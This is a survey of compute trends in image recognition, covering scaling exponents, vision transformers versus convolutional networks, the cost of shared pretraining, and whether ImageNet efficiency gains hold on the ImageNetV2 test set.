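The compute needed for any fixed accuracy fell, but the compute behind the most accurate systems rose. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) compared the ImageNet error of 51 networks with the compute each needed for one pass. Compute grew as roughly the ninth power of performance, defined as one divided by the error (the slope of error against compute was −0.11 on logarithmic axes). At that rate, halving the error would take about 500 (2⁹) times as much compute per pass. The exponent's 95% interval is 7 to 13.9, so the multiple could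 be anywhere from about 130 to 15,000.

For 13 networks, Thompson and colleagues could use the hardware and training time to estimate something closer to training compute than compute per pass is. With that estimate, the exponent was about 14, so halving the error takes about 16,000 times as much compute.

Thompson and colleagues projected that reducing the error from 11.5%, the best at the time, to 5% would take about 10⁵ times more compute and cost $100 billion. That matches compute rising with the 14th power of the factor by which the error falls. With the ninth power, the same reduction would take about 1,800 times more compute. The projection therefore depends mainly on the fit to 13 networks. With an exponential, another plausible curve, the projected cost was $10¹⁹. They used these figures to show how much methods would have to improve, and did not expect anyone to spend such sums.

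Compute per pass explained 43% of the variation in performance, and adding the year explained another 12%. Three years of better methods improved performance about as much as using ten times the compute, which is equivalent to doubling compute every 11 months. This is close to the nine months that Erdil and Besiroglu estimated, but their dataset extends this one, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

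Thompson and colleagues also suggested why learned systems need so much compute. Large networks have more adjustable numbers than training images, so their size has to grow with the number of images. Training compute is roughly proportional to network size times the number of images, so it grows with the square of the number of images. Statistical theory implies that error is at best inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. Halving the error therefore takes at least 4 times the images and 16 times the compute, which means compute grows with at least the fourth power of the reduction in error. The measured exponents are much higher, and Thompson and colleagues took this as a sign that large improvements in method were still possible.

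One simulation compared expert knowledge with flexibility, using a simple statistical model in which 10 of 1,000 possible factors mattered. An expert version, which used nine of the right factors and one wrong one, learned quickly from few examples and then levelled off. A flexible version that considered all 1,000 factors needed 1,500 examples to match what a perfectly informed version achieved with 15. Adding a technique that favours simple answers reduced this to 175 examples but saved much less computation. With enough data, the flexible version using this technique overtook the expert version.

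Hand-engineered features and neural networks may differ in the same way. But the expert's plateau in the simulation follows directly from the decision to leave out a factor that matters. A simulation can't show whether the designers of SIFT left out something that no later stage could recover, which is the open question about Fisher vectors.

### Training budgets before and after 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems published since 1952, chosen because they were widely cited, historically important or the best of their time. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled about every six months. For the 25 vision systems alone, the doubling time was 6.0 months (interval 5.1 to 7.4).

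Compute showed no visible jump between 2010 and 2012, and starting the new trend in either year gives almost the same result. AlexNet used about six times as much compute as the trend line predicts for September 2012, which is not unusual in data that vary so widely. It therefore looks more like an early point on a steeper trend than a sudden increase in compute. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 as the start because researchers were already training large networks on graphics cards by then.

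The earlier trend is less certain, because it relies on only 19 systems over nearly six decades, from many fields besides vision. The later trend is slower than the one in OpenAI's *AI and compute*, where compute doubled every 3.4 months across 15 systems up to 2018. In data for almost the same period, Sevilla and colleagues found a similar doubling time of 3.7 months. They attribute the high rate to a separate group of very large company projects that began with AlphaGo in late 2015. Mixing those projects with ordinary systems makes growth look faster than it was in either group.

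Later estimates have hardly changed the rate. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* used three times as many systems and found growth of 4.1 times a year from 2010 to May 2024, still a doubling every six months. Among the ten largest systems at any given time, growth slowed to about 4.2 times a year after 2018. By September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the rate for notable systems at 4.4 times a year and attributed most of the growth to higher spending.

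### Less compute for old results, more for new ones

Two systems from 2019 show how the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy could fall while the compute used to set records rose. EfficientNet-b0 matched AlexNet's accuracy with 1/44 of its compute. NoisyStudent, which held the ImageNet record at 88.4% top-1, used a much larger version of the same EfficientNet design and trained for six days on about 1,000 of Google's AI chips. Thompson and colleagues estimate the hardware's capacity over that run at about 10²³ FLOP. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak, they performed 3 × 10²² FLOP, more than 60,000 times what AlexNet used.

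An improvement in method can either reduce the compute needed to reach an old accuracy or raise the accuracy of a large run. Researchers mostly chose higher accuracy, because journals and contests reward records. At any given date, the compute required rises steeply with accuracy. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, reaching 84% in 2022 takes about 150 times as much compute as reaching 80%. In 2012 the ratio would have been about 4,600, so better methods greatly reduced the extra compute needed for the last few points, though it remained large.

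Forecasters define effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Training compute for vision grew about fourfold a year. If the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, algorithmic efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year and effective compute about tenfold. A halving time of 16 months lowers these rates to 1.7-fold and about 6.7-fold. Over a decade, the choice between the two halving times changes the estimated growth in effective compute by a factor of more than 50.

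### Criticisms of the nine-month figure

The nine-month estimate is still in use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes it among four measures of efficiency progress and repeats the interval of 4 to 25 months.

The formula may also fail to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, which is a more serious problem than the width of that interval. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) examines this problem in a later study of language models that used a similar approach. Such estimates divide the yearly improvement by the effect of scale. If the teams with the best methods in any given year tended to use less compute, compute would look less useful than it is, and the estimated rate of progress would be too high. The estimate would be too low if those teams tended to use more compute.

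The note compares the fitted effect of scale with experiments that held the method fixed, and its first estimate is that the language-model study overstated progress about ninefold. The work described here doesn't include the same comparison for the ImageNet formula, so the factor of nine can't be assumed to apply to it. But the formula is sensitive to the same error. If the true coefficient for compute were twice the fitted 0.154 and the yearly improvement stayed the same, the halving time would be 16 months, the figure that Hernandez and Brown measured directly.

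Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "algorithmic progress" "a bit of a misnomer", because better data also reduces the compute needed. The measured rate also depends on the reference algorithm. For language models, *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reports that the rate can look exponential against one reference algorithm and zero against another.

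A critic in the discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objected to separating the effect of better methods from that of more compute, because researchers find better methods by using compute for experiments. The critic argued that if compute stopped growing, methods would improve more slowly and the nine-month rate would not continue. Another commenter replied that these experiments are mostly small, so a limit on only the largest training runs would have less effect. Neither had data on how much compute the experiments used, and the ImageNet studies left it out.

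## Vision transformers and large-scale pretraining, 2020 to 2026: a second change in compute

Image recognition changed methods again eight years after AlexNet. The compute figures for this change are much better than those for the 2012 shift, because researchers trained the old and new methods on the same images and published the FLOP for both. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a network design that already dominated language processing, to photographs with as few changes as possible. They called the result a vision transformer, or ViT.

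### How a vision transformer processes an image

ViT-B/16 (B for "base" size, 16 for the width of a patch in pixels) divides a 224 × 224 image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which the program multiplies by a learned matrix to get a vector of 768 numbers. It then adds a learned vector for the patch's position in the grid. Without these position vectors, the network could not distinguish an image from the same image with its patches shuffled. The program also adds one vector to the sequence that belongs to no patch, and the network uses it to gather information for the final answer.

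Twelve layers then update the 197 vectors. The main step in each layer is self-attention. From each vector, the program computes a query q, a key k and a value v by multiplying with three learned matrices. The weight that patch i gives to patch j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the query. The weights for patch i add up to 1, and the patch receives the weighted sum of all the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. If the query from a patch with a dog's ear matches the key from a patch with a nose, information about the nose flows to the ear patch, however far apart they are. Each layer does this twelve times in parallel with different matrices, and then passes every vector separately through a small two-layer network.

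Convolutional filters are small and shared across the image, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that an ear looks the same wherever it appears. A vision transformer also processes every patch with the same matrices, but self-attention connects all the patches from the first layer, and the position vectors initially contain no information about which patches are neighbours. The network has to learn this from the training images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after pretraining, nearby patches had similar position vectors and some of the attention steps in the early layers concentrated on close neighbours, much as a convolution does. In a test with five labelled images per category, removing the position vectors lowered accuracy only from 64.2% to 61.4%. Most of the information needed for classification was evidently in the patches themselves, as results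 from the BagNets had also suggested.

Self-attention compares every patch with every other, so its arithmetic grows with the square of the number of patches. These comparisons take about 4% of ViT-B/16's 35 billion FLOP per image at 224 pixels, but would take more than half of the total at 1,280 pixels. *Vision-TTT* (Kong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) replaced self-attention in a small vision transformer with a step whose arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of patches. This saved 79% of the FLOP at 1,280 pixels, though much less can be saved at ImageNet's usual image size.

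### Behind on ImageNet, ahead on 300 million images

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 on the contest's 1.28 million images alone and reached 77.9% top-1 accuracy. The larger ViT-L/16 used 3.5 times as much compute and reached only 76.5%. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) lists ResNet-152, an older convolutional network, at 78.3%. By operation count, training ViT-B/16 for 300 passes through the images took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while training ResNet-152 for the usual 90 passes takes about 7.7 × 10¹⁸. ViT-B/16 therefore used about five times the compute for slightly lower accuracy, even though its final score came from larger images.

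The order reversed when the team pretrained both kinds of network on Google's JFT-300M collection and then fine-tuned them (continued the training) on ImageNet.

| Pretraining FLOP, ResNet and ViT | ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 and 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 77.5% | 80.7% |
| 2.0 and 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 82.1% | 84.4% |
| 5.6 and 7.8 × 10²⁰ | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| 1.1 and 1.6 × 10²¹ | 85.6% | 87.1% |
| 3.3 and 4.3 × 10²¹ | 87.2% | 88.1% |

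*Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning.*

The accuracy gap narrows toward the bottom of the table, but the compute ratio hardly changes. A ResNet needed 1.7 times as much compute as a ViT to reach 80.7%, and 2.1 times as much to reach about 87.1%. Interpolating between the other ResNets gives a ratio of about 2.3. Across an almost thirtyfold range of compute budgets, the ViT therefore needed roughly half as much compute as a ResNet to reach the same accuracy. Dosovitskiy and colleagues estimated that ResNets needed 2 to 4 times as much compute to match the ViT's average accuracy over five benchmarks.

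The savings in compute were larger when transformers were compared with the record holders of the time. The best transformer, ViT-H/14, reached 88.55% after 2,500 core-days of pretraining on TPUv3 chips, Google's AI processors. The best ResNet had taken 9,900 core-days to reach 87.5%, and NoisyStudent 12,300 to reach 88.4%. But according to the paper, those runs also differed in training schedule and optimiser, so the factor of two from the controlled comparison is the better estimate of the architecture's contribution.

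The assumptions built into convolutions saved compute at small budgets. A hybrid network that passed the image through ResNet layers before the transformer reached 84.9% with 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about half of what a pure transformer needed for 84.4%. At around 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, both networks scored 87.1%. The same assumptions also helped when there was less pretraining data. ViT-B/32 did much worse than a ResNet-50 that used similar compute after pretraining on 9 million JFT images, but better after 90 million.

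### Separating the architecture from the training recipe

Dosovitskiy and colleagues had written that transformers "do not generalize well when trained on insufficient amounts of data". Two months later, Touvron and colleagues showed that a better training recipe removed most of the apparent need for more photographs. Their version, DeiT, used the same architecture and reached 81.8% accuracy when trained on ImageNet alone, or 83.1% after fine-tuning on larger images. Training made 300 passes through the dataset, as it had for the original, so the compute was again about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which took 53 hours on eight GPUs.

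The recipe mainly varied the training images more strongly, by distorting them, erasing random rectangles and blending pairs of pictures. Accuracy was 81.8% with the full recipe, 75.8% without the two kinds of blending, and 74.5% with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of AdamW, an optimiser commonly used to train language models. Two other omissions left accuracy below 5%, although Touvron and colleagues suspected that other settings might have prevented this.

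Touvron and colleagues also had DeiT learn from the predictions of a "teacher", a convolutional network that scored 82.9%. After 1,000 passes over the training images and fine-tuning on larger images, DeiT reached 85.2%, compared with 84.2% for the same architecture pretrained on JFT-300M. Including the compute to train and run the teacher, this took roughly 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, almost exactly as much as the JFT run, but used less than a two-hundredth as many photographs. A convolutional teacher worked better than a transformer of similar accuracy. They thought this was probably because DeiT picked up the convolutional network's assumptions about images from its predictions.

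Convolutional networks also benefited from a better training recipe. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary ResNet-50 with a recipe close to DeiT's, and its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8%. Part of the gain came from using 3.3 times the compute, because the new recipe took 300 passes through the training data instead of 90.

They then changed the network step by step to resemble Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. Adopting a 4 × 4 patch grid at the input added 0.1 points. Filtering each feature separately in a wider network added 1.0, and removing most of the nonlinear steps added 0.7. The finished network, ConvNeXt-T, scored 82.1% without using attention, against 81.3% for a Swin that used the same compute. When they arranged its blocks as in a ViT, with the same resolution in every layer, the convolutional version scored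 82.0% and the transformer 81.8%.

ConvNeXt also performed well with more data. Pretrained on the full ImageNet collection of 14 million pictures, ConvNeXt-XL reached 87.8% accuracy, while a ViT-L/16 with almost the same pretraining compute reached 86.8%. Contrary to expectation, convolutions did not fall behind when data was plentiful, at least up to a dataset of that size.

### Scaling curves up to 90%

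The longest scaling curve for vision transformers comes from *Scaling Vision Transformers*, whose networks ranged from 5 million to 2 billion weights and from less than one TPUv3 core-day to more than 10,000. The best accuracy at each budget followed the curve

error = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

This is the earlier power law with a plateau, here written c, plus a new constant, d. This constant flattens the curve at the low-compute end, since even a program that always gives the most common answer is sometimes right. The paper relates c to the limits of ImageNet, so the plateau may reflect the test more than transformers.

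A run stays on the curonly if the network and the image collection grow along with the compute. The paper measured accuracy by fitting a simple classifier to each network's output, using ten labelled images per category. With 30 million pretraining images, ViT-L/16's accuracy peaked at 72.2%, then fell to 67.2% when training ran ten times as long. With 3 billion images, training for that longer period took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and reached 81.5%. The smallest networks gained almost nothing from the extra images. One with 5.5 million weights scored 51.6% with 30 million images and 52.1% with 3 billion.

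The largest network, ViT-G/14, processed about 20 billion images in training, counting repeats, at 965 billion FLOP per forward pass. Its training took 5.9 × 10²² FLOP, about 125,000 times as much as AlexNet's. Its accuracy of 90.45% was the record in 2021. It had half the error of the transformer trained with the least compute in the JFT-300M experiments (19.3%), but used about 1,100 times as much compute. That increase is roughly in line with what Thompson and colleagues had found for earlier networks.

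*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) was the first published comparison of a convolutional network with vision transformers at a similar pretraining budget. It used NFNet, a purely convolutional design from 2021, and 4 billion JFT images. The loss on held-out images fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes as compute grew. The largest network reached 90.3% accuracy after 110,000 core-hours on TPU-v4 chips, and 90.4% with a modified fine-tuning run that used the same amount of compute. Smith and colleagues estimated that ViT-g/14, which scored 90.2%, would take 120,000 core-hours on those chips, and ViT-G/14 280,000.

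*Getting ViT in Shape* (Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) redesigned a vision transformer, using scaling laws to choose its width and depth. The resulting model matched NFNet's 90.3% accuracy and needs less than half as much compute as ViT-g/14 to label an image. Pretraining it would take about 130,000 core-hours.

| Network | Kind | Training images | Top-1 accuracy | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
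| ResNet-50, original recipe | Convolutional | 1.28 million | 76.1% | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| ResNet-50, new recipe | Convolutional | 1.28 million | 78.8% | 8.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 1.28 million | 77.9% | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 1.28 million | 81.8% | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 1.28 million | 82.1% | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 1.28 million | 83.8% | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ |
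| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 14 million | 86.8% | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvNeXt-XL | Convolutional | 14 million | 87.8% | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 3 billion | 90.2% | about 2.5 × 10²² |
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 4 billion | 90.3% | about 2.3 × 10²² |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 3 billion | 90.45% | 5.9 × 10²² |

*FLOP figures are estimates from published network sizes and schedules. Those for ViT-g/14 and NFNet scale ViT-G/14's figure by core-hours, assuming equal utilisation.*

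At 90% accuracy, the transformers' twofold advantage of 2020 had disappeared. That advantage was over ResNets, a 2015 design, and Smith and colleagues complained that many papers on transformers used such weak baselines. Their own comparison isn't perfectly even either, because NFNet had a somewhat larger training set and its designers had tuned it for TPU-v4. On the older TPU-v3 it would take about 250,000 core-hours (the paper prints "250", evidently missing the thousands), while ViT-g/14 took 210,000. A 20% difference in either direction is too small to count as a change in the compute requirement.

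Transformers had other advantages. Smith and colleagues note that the same components can serve for text and images. Their arithmetic also suits the hardware because it is mostly large matrix multiplications. In energy measurements by Cortes and colleagues, ViT-B/16 needed 3.8 times as many FLOP per image as ConvNeXt-Tiny but finished training in 9.1 hours, compared with 10.6 for ConvNeXt-Tiny.

### How to count the cost of a shared network

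AlexNet's training run produced a network for one task. A pretrained network can serve many, so its cost for any one of them depends on how people divide the bill. If pretraining takes P, adapting the network to a task takes A, and n tasks share the network, then

cost per task = P/n + A

With n = 1 this is the full cost. As n grows, it approaches the cost of adaptation alone.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained ViT-L/16 on JFT-300M with 1.57 × 10²¹ FLOP. They then fine-tuned it on ImageNet for 20,000 steps of 512 images each at 384 × 384 pixels. A forward pass at that resolution takes 383 billion FLOP per image, and training takes three times as much, so fine-tuning used 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The fine-tuned model reached 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet.

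| What the figure includes | FLOP for 87.1% on ImageNet | Relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation only | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 25 |
| Adaptation and a share, 100 tasks | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | 58 |
| Adaptation and a share, 10 tasks | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 360 |
| Adaptation and all the pretraining | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 3,400 |

The figures for the same network at the same accuracy differ by a factor of more than 130. The range is even wider for smaller tasks. Adapting ViT-L/16 to a benchmark of cat and dog breeds took 500 steps, or 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than AlexNet's whole training run. If each task would otherwise need a DeiT-B trained from scratch at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, sharing the pretrained network saves compute overall only when about 55 or more tasks use it.

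The full cost should be compared with AlexNet's, because reaching 87.1% this way required all of that computation. Adaptation cost measures what a laboratory needs once the weights are available. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) reports it for recognising British wildlife in photographs from automatic cameras. Adapting one pretrained network took 44 minutes and 0.19 kilowatt-hours of GPU energy, and adapting another, from the DINOv3 family, took 91 minutes and 0.39 kilowatt-hours. The paper states that these figures exclude pretraining. A share is the fairest way to divide the energy used, but n is rarely known and keeps growing as long as people use the network.

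Even the full compute figure usually covers only one successful run. *DINOv2* (2023) reports 22,000 GPU-hours for pretraining its ViT-g network and 1,000 for fine-tuning it on ImageNet, but around 200,000 GPU-days (4.8 million GPU-hours) for the whole project, about 220 times as much as the pretraining run. Epoch AI's convention of counting pretraining but not trial runs would therefore leave out more than 99% of the project's compute. The convention allows comparison with older systems, since few papers report their trial runs, but it would hide any growth in the compute used to search for good methods.

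### Pretraining without category labels

JFT's labels still came from a fixed list of categories. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) replaced the list with 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Its system, CLIP, trains an image network and a text network together so that matching images and texts get more similar vectors than mismatched ones. A program can then classify a photograph without any labelled examples by comparing the photograph's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a strawberry".

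The team trained eight versions over nearly a hundredfold range of compute, and performance on new tasks rose smoothly with compute. *Scaling Vision Transformers* lists an ImageNet accuracy of 85.4% for ViT-L/14. An image network of that size needs about 160 billion FLOP to process a 224-pixel image, so one training pass through the pairs takes 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, not counting the text network. Ten passes without category labels would already use more compute than the full pretraining of ViT-L/16 on JFT-300M, which used labels.

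Other methods pretrain on images alone. Dosovitskiy and colleagues hid half of the patches in each image and trained ViT-B/16 to predict their average colours. After fine-tuning, the model scored 79.9%, two points above training from scratch and four below pretraining with labels. By operation count, the training used about 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly twice as much as the labelled version, though much shorter runs gave similar gains.

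DINO trains a network to produce matching outputs for different crops of one picture. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that adding ten small crops per picture raised accuracy from 72.5% to 74.6% and cut training time from 46 hours to 24. The best result on two eight-GPU servers was 76.1%, after three days, or about 1,150 GPU-hours. This matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, which had learned all its features from labels.

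Its successors took far more computation: DINOv2 took 22,000 GPU-hours, 19 times as many, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports 61,440 hours on faster H100 cards for a network with 7 billion weights. If each card ran at 30 to 50% of a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the DINOv3 run took roughly 10²³ FLOP, more than ViT-G/14 took. It used 47 megawatt-hours of energy, about 120,000 times as much as the wildlife team used to adapt a DINOv3 network. That team must have adapted a much smaller version, because its training fit into 4.4 gigabytes of memory. The whole DINOv3 project took about 9 million GPU-hours.

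### ImageNet results by late 2026

ViT-G/14, at 90.45%, is still the most accurate of the networks described here, although runs such as DINOv3's have since used more compute. One reason is that the benchmark leaves little room for improvement. ViT-G/14 used about 14 times the pretraining compute of ViT-H/14 and scored 1.9 points higher on ImageNet's official labels, but only 0.1 points higher (90.8% versus 90.7%) on ReaL, a corrected set of labels for the same images. Much of the apparent progress near 90% may therefore come from learning which of several defensible labels is the official one.

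Many designers now compare small networks by training them only on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. *LiAuto-MindViT* (2026) reports 83.9% accuracy for a hybrid network with 37 million weights, while ConvNeXt-B scored 83.8% with 89 million. The small version of Vision-TTT matched DeiT-B's 81.8% with 30% of the arithmetic per image, but ConvNeXt-T had reached 82.1% with even less in 2022. On this evidence, the compute per image needed for about 82% fell fourfold between DeiT and ConvNeXt and has not clearly fallen since. However, Kong and colleagues designed Vision-TTT mainly to save compute on large images.

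### The change of 2020 beside the change of 2012

Convolutional networks were still improving when transformers overtook them. ResNets had not reached a plateau even with the most compute Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave them, and a convolutional network had already reached 90.2% accuracy when ViT-G/14 reached 90.45%. Nobody knows whether Fisher vectors had reached a plateau by 2012, because nobody tried them with AlexNet's compute. Smith and colleagues did test convolutional networks with as much compute as transformers, three years after the field had begun to leave them, and found no gap in accuracy between the two. Their result shows that researchers can abandon a method that still scales as well as its replacement. It doesn't show that Fisher vectors would also have caught up, because convolutional networks and transformers both learn all their features, while hand-engineered pipelines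 do not.

Convolutional networks and vision transformers both did badly at small scale, but mainly when data was scarce. Without pretraining, a network like AlexNet was much less accurate than older methods on Caltech-101, and ViT-B/16 was slightly less accurate than ResNet-152 on ImageNet. With 300 million images, the transformer was ahead even at the smallest compute budget in the comparison. Its disadvantage on ImageNet lasted only until DeiT. By contrast, the measured convolutional networks did not reach 74% top-5 accuracy with as little compute as Fisher vectors until 2018 or 2019.

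The change to transformers at first lowered the total compute behind the best result. ViT-H/14 set its record with about a fifth of NoisyStudent's core-days, whereas AlexNet had used about 43 times as much compute as the best hand-engineered system of the year before. The saving ended eight months later, when ViT-G/14 took more than 500,000 core-hours, or over 20,000 core-days, compared with NoisyStudent's 12,300.

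The kind of data in short supply also changed. In 2012 it was hand-checked photographs, which ImageNet provided free to any laboratory. The networks in this section that passed 90% learned from 3 to 4 billion loosely labelled images that belong to Google, so outsiders could not repeat the runs even with enough chips. Labels for the final task became much less of a constraint. ViT-G/14 reached 84.9% with ten labelled pictures per category, less than 1% of the contest's training set. CLIP and DINO then removed the need for category labels in pretraining, which left the supply of varied images and the compute to process them as the main limits.

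## Whether the efficiency gains hold on new test images

Hernandez and Brown measured the 44-fold reduction in compute by comparing networks with equal accuracy on the same 50,000 validation images. The labels of those images are public, and researchers have used the images for years to choose network designs and training settings. This selection favors designs that do well on them partly by luck, so later networks may have come to fit those particular images, a problem known as adaptive overfitting. If it happened on a large scale, a 2019 network that matches AlexNet on the validation images would do worse than AlexNet on other photographs. Matching AlexNet on those other photographs would then take more compute than the measurements suggest.

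### A second ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues looked for adaptive overfitting by building a new test set, ImageNetV2, with ImageNet's original procedure. They searched Flickr, the source of almost all the validation images, for photographs from the year after ImageNet's July 2012 release (two years for some categories). They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on a network trained on ImageNet. This gave them 208,145 candidates.

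Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked at grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given category. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some of the original validation images, so the team could measure old and new images on the same scale. For each category, the team sorted the old images into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. It also reviewed every image by hand, replaced wrong ones and near-duplicates, and tested no networks until the set was final. The 10,000 new images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old ones.

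| Classifier | Old images | New images | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, the most accurate tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 63.3% | 12.8 |
| VGG-19 | 71.0% | 58.6% | 12.4 |
| MobileNet | 71.0% | 57.4% | 13.6 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 58.2% | 45.3% | 12.8 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors, 256 clusters | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| Fisher vectors, 16 clusters | 21.2% | 15.0% | 6.2 |

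*Top-1 accuracy.*

All the networks lost between 10 and 14 percentage points. Chance can't explain this, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is about one point. But the networks stayed in almost the same order, and their scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Adaptive overfitting should hurt the latest networks most, since their designers had the most past results on the old images to learn from. The slope of accuracy on the new images against accuracy on the old ones would then be less than 1. The measured slope was above 1 (interval 1.07 to 1.19), so the most accurate networks lost slightly less accuracy than the others. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder and that overfitting was an unlikely cause of the drop. They could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every network's accuracy by about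 the same amount.

They also trained ResNet-50 five more times, each time holding back a different 50,000 of the training images and adding the validation images to the training set. Top-5 accuracy on the held-back images was about 92.6% each time, compared with 92.5% on the validation images. If researchers had overfitted to the validation images in particular, the network should have done worse on the held-back images.

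### Fisher vectors on the new images

Recht and colleagues wrote their own Fisher vector system to see whether older methods followed the same pattern. Its top-5 accuracy was 17 points below the published 2012 result. Its largest variant scored 24.1% on the new images, while the straight line predicts 18.8%. The straight line doesn't work at low accuracies, and if extended far enough it predicts scores below zero, so this gap doesn't show that hand-engineered features cope better with new photographs.

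They found a better fit with a simple model. Suppose each image has a difficulty drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and each classifier has a skill s. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If a classifier labels an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), its accuracy on the whole test set is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

If z is the value for which Φ(z) equals a classifier's accuracy, then on two test sets with different μ and σ,

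z(new) = u × z(old) + v

where u and v depend only on the test sets. Every classifier should therefore lie on one line, whatever its method, provided that all of them find the same images hard.

A line drawn on this scale through AlexNet and PNASNet predicts scores of 25.3% for the largest Fisher vector system and 14.5% for the smallest, and their actual scores were 24.1% and 15.0%. The hand-engineered systems therefore lost about as much accuracy on the new images as equally accurate networks would have, which suggests that AlexNet's lead over them in 2012 was not specific to the old test images. The evidence is weaker because the Fisher vector systems tested were not as good as the published ones.

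The slope of that line is about 0.94, so the finding that better networks lose less depends on measuring in percentage points. In the model, a slope below 1 means only that difficulty varies more among the new images, not that the networks overfit. But the lower slope does weaken the slope of 1.11 as evidence against overfitting.

Another method without learned features had a similar result on CIFAR-10. Random-feature classifiers use a single layer of filters copied from random patches of the training images, and learn only the final classifier from labels. On 2,000 new images, the accuracy of four versions fell from 83–86% to 68–73%. The line fitted to all the CIFAR-10 classifiers, which has a slope of 1.69, predicts these scores to within about two points. The best network's accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%.

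### How much of the drop came from choosing the images

Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same candidate images. One contained only images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and average accuracy on it was 3.2 points lower than on the old images, instead of 11.8. The other contained the ten most often selected images in each category, and average accuracy on it was 2.1 points higher than on the old images. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on how closely the selection frequencies of old and new images match.

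Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that the new Flickr pictures did not match ImageNet's in how often people would select them. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of that rate. Flickr searches return many poor matches, while ImageNet's pictures had already passed a similar screening. If a Flickr candidate and an ImageNet picture each get eight votes out of ten, the candidate is therefore more likely to have scored that high by chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times. A few will land heads every time and look double-headed, but more flips would show that they are fair.

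Forty workers judged each image in the old and new sets. The average selection frequency, the share of workers who said an image matched its label, was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder than its builders had intended. Weighting the new images to match the old ones' remeasured frequencies reduced the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies based on 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, and correcting for that noise gave a drop of 4.6 points by one method and 3.6 (±1.5) by another. A reanalysis of the original votes supported the explanation that noise had inflated the drop, which grew from 12 to 14 points when only five workers per image were counted instead of ten.

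The correction also lowered the slope from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. That left better networks with no clear advantage or disadvantage on the new images.

Images that show several objects may also account for part of the drop. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found that 48% of ImageNetV2 images should have more than one label. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to such images being more common in the new set. Workers may be less likely to select a cluttered image, so this explanation may overlap with the selection effect, and the two can't simply be added together.

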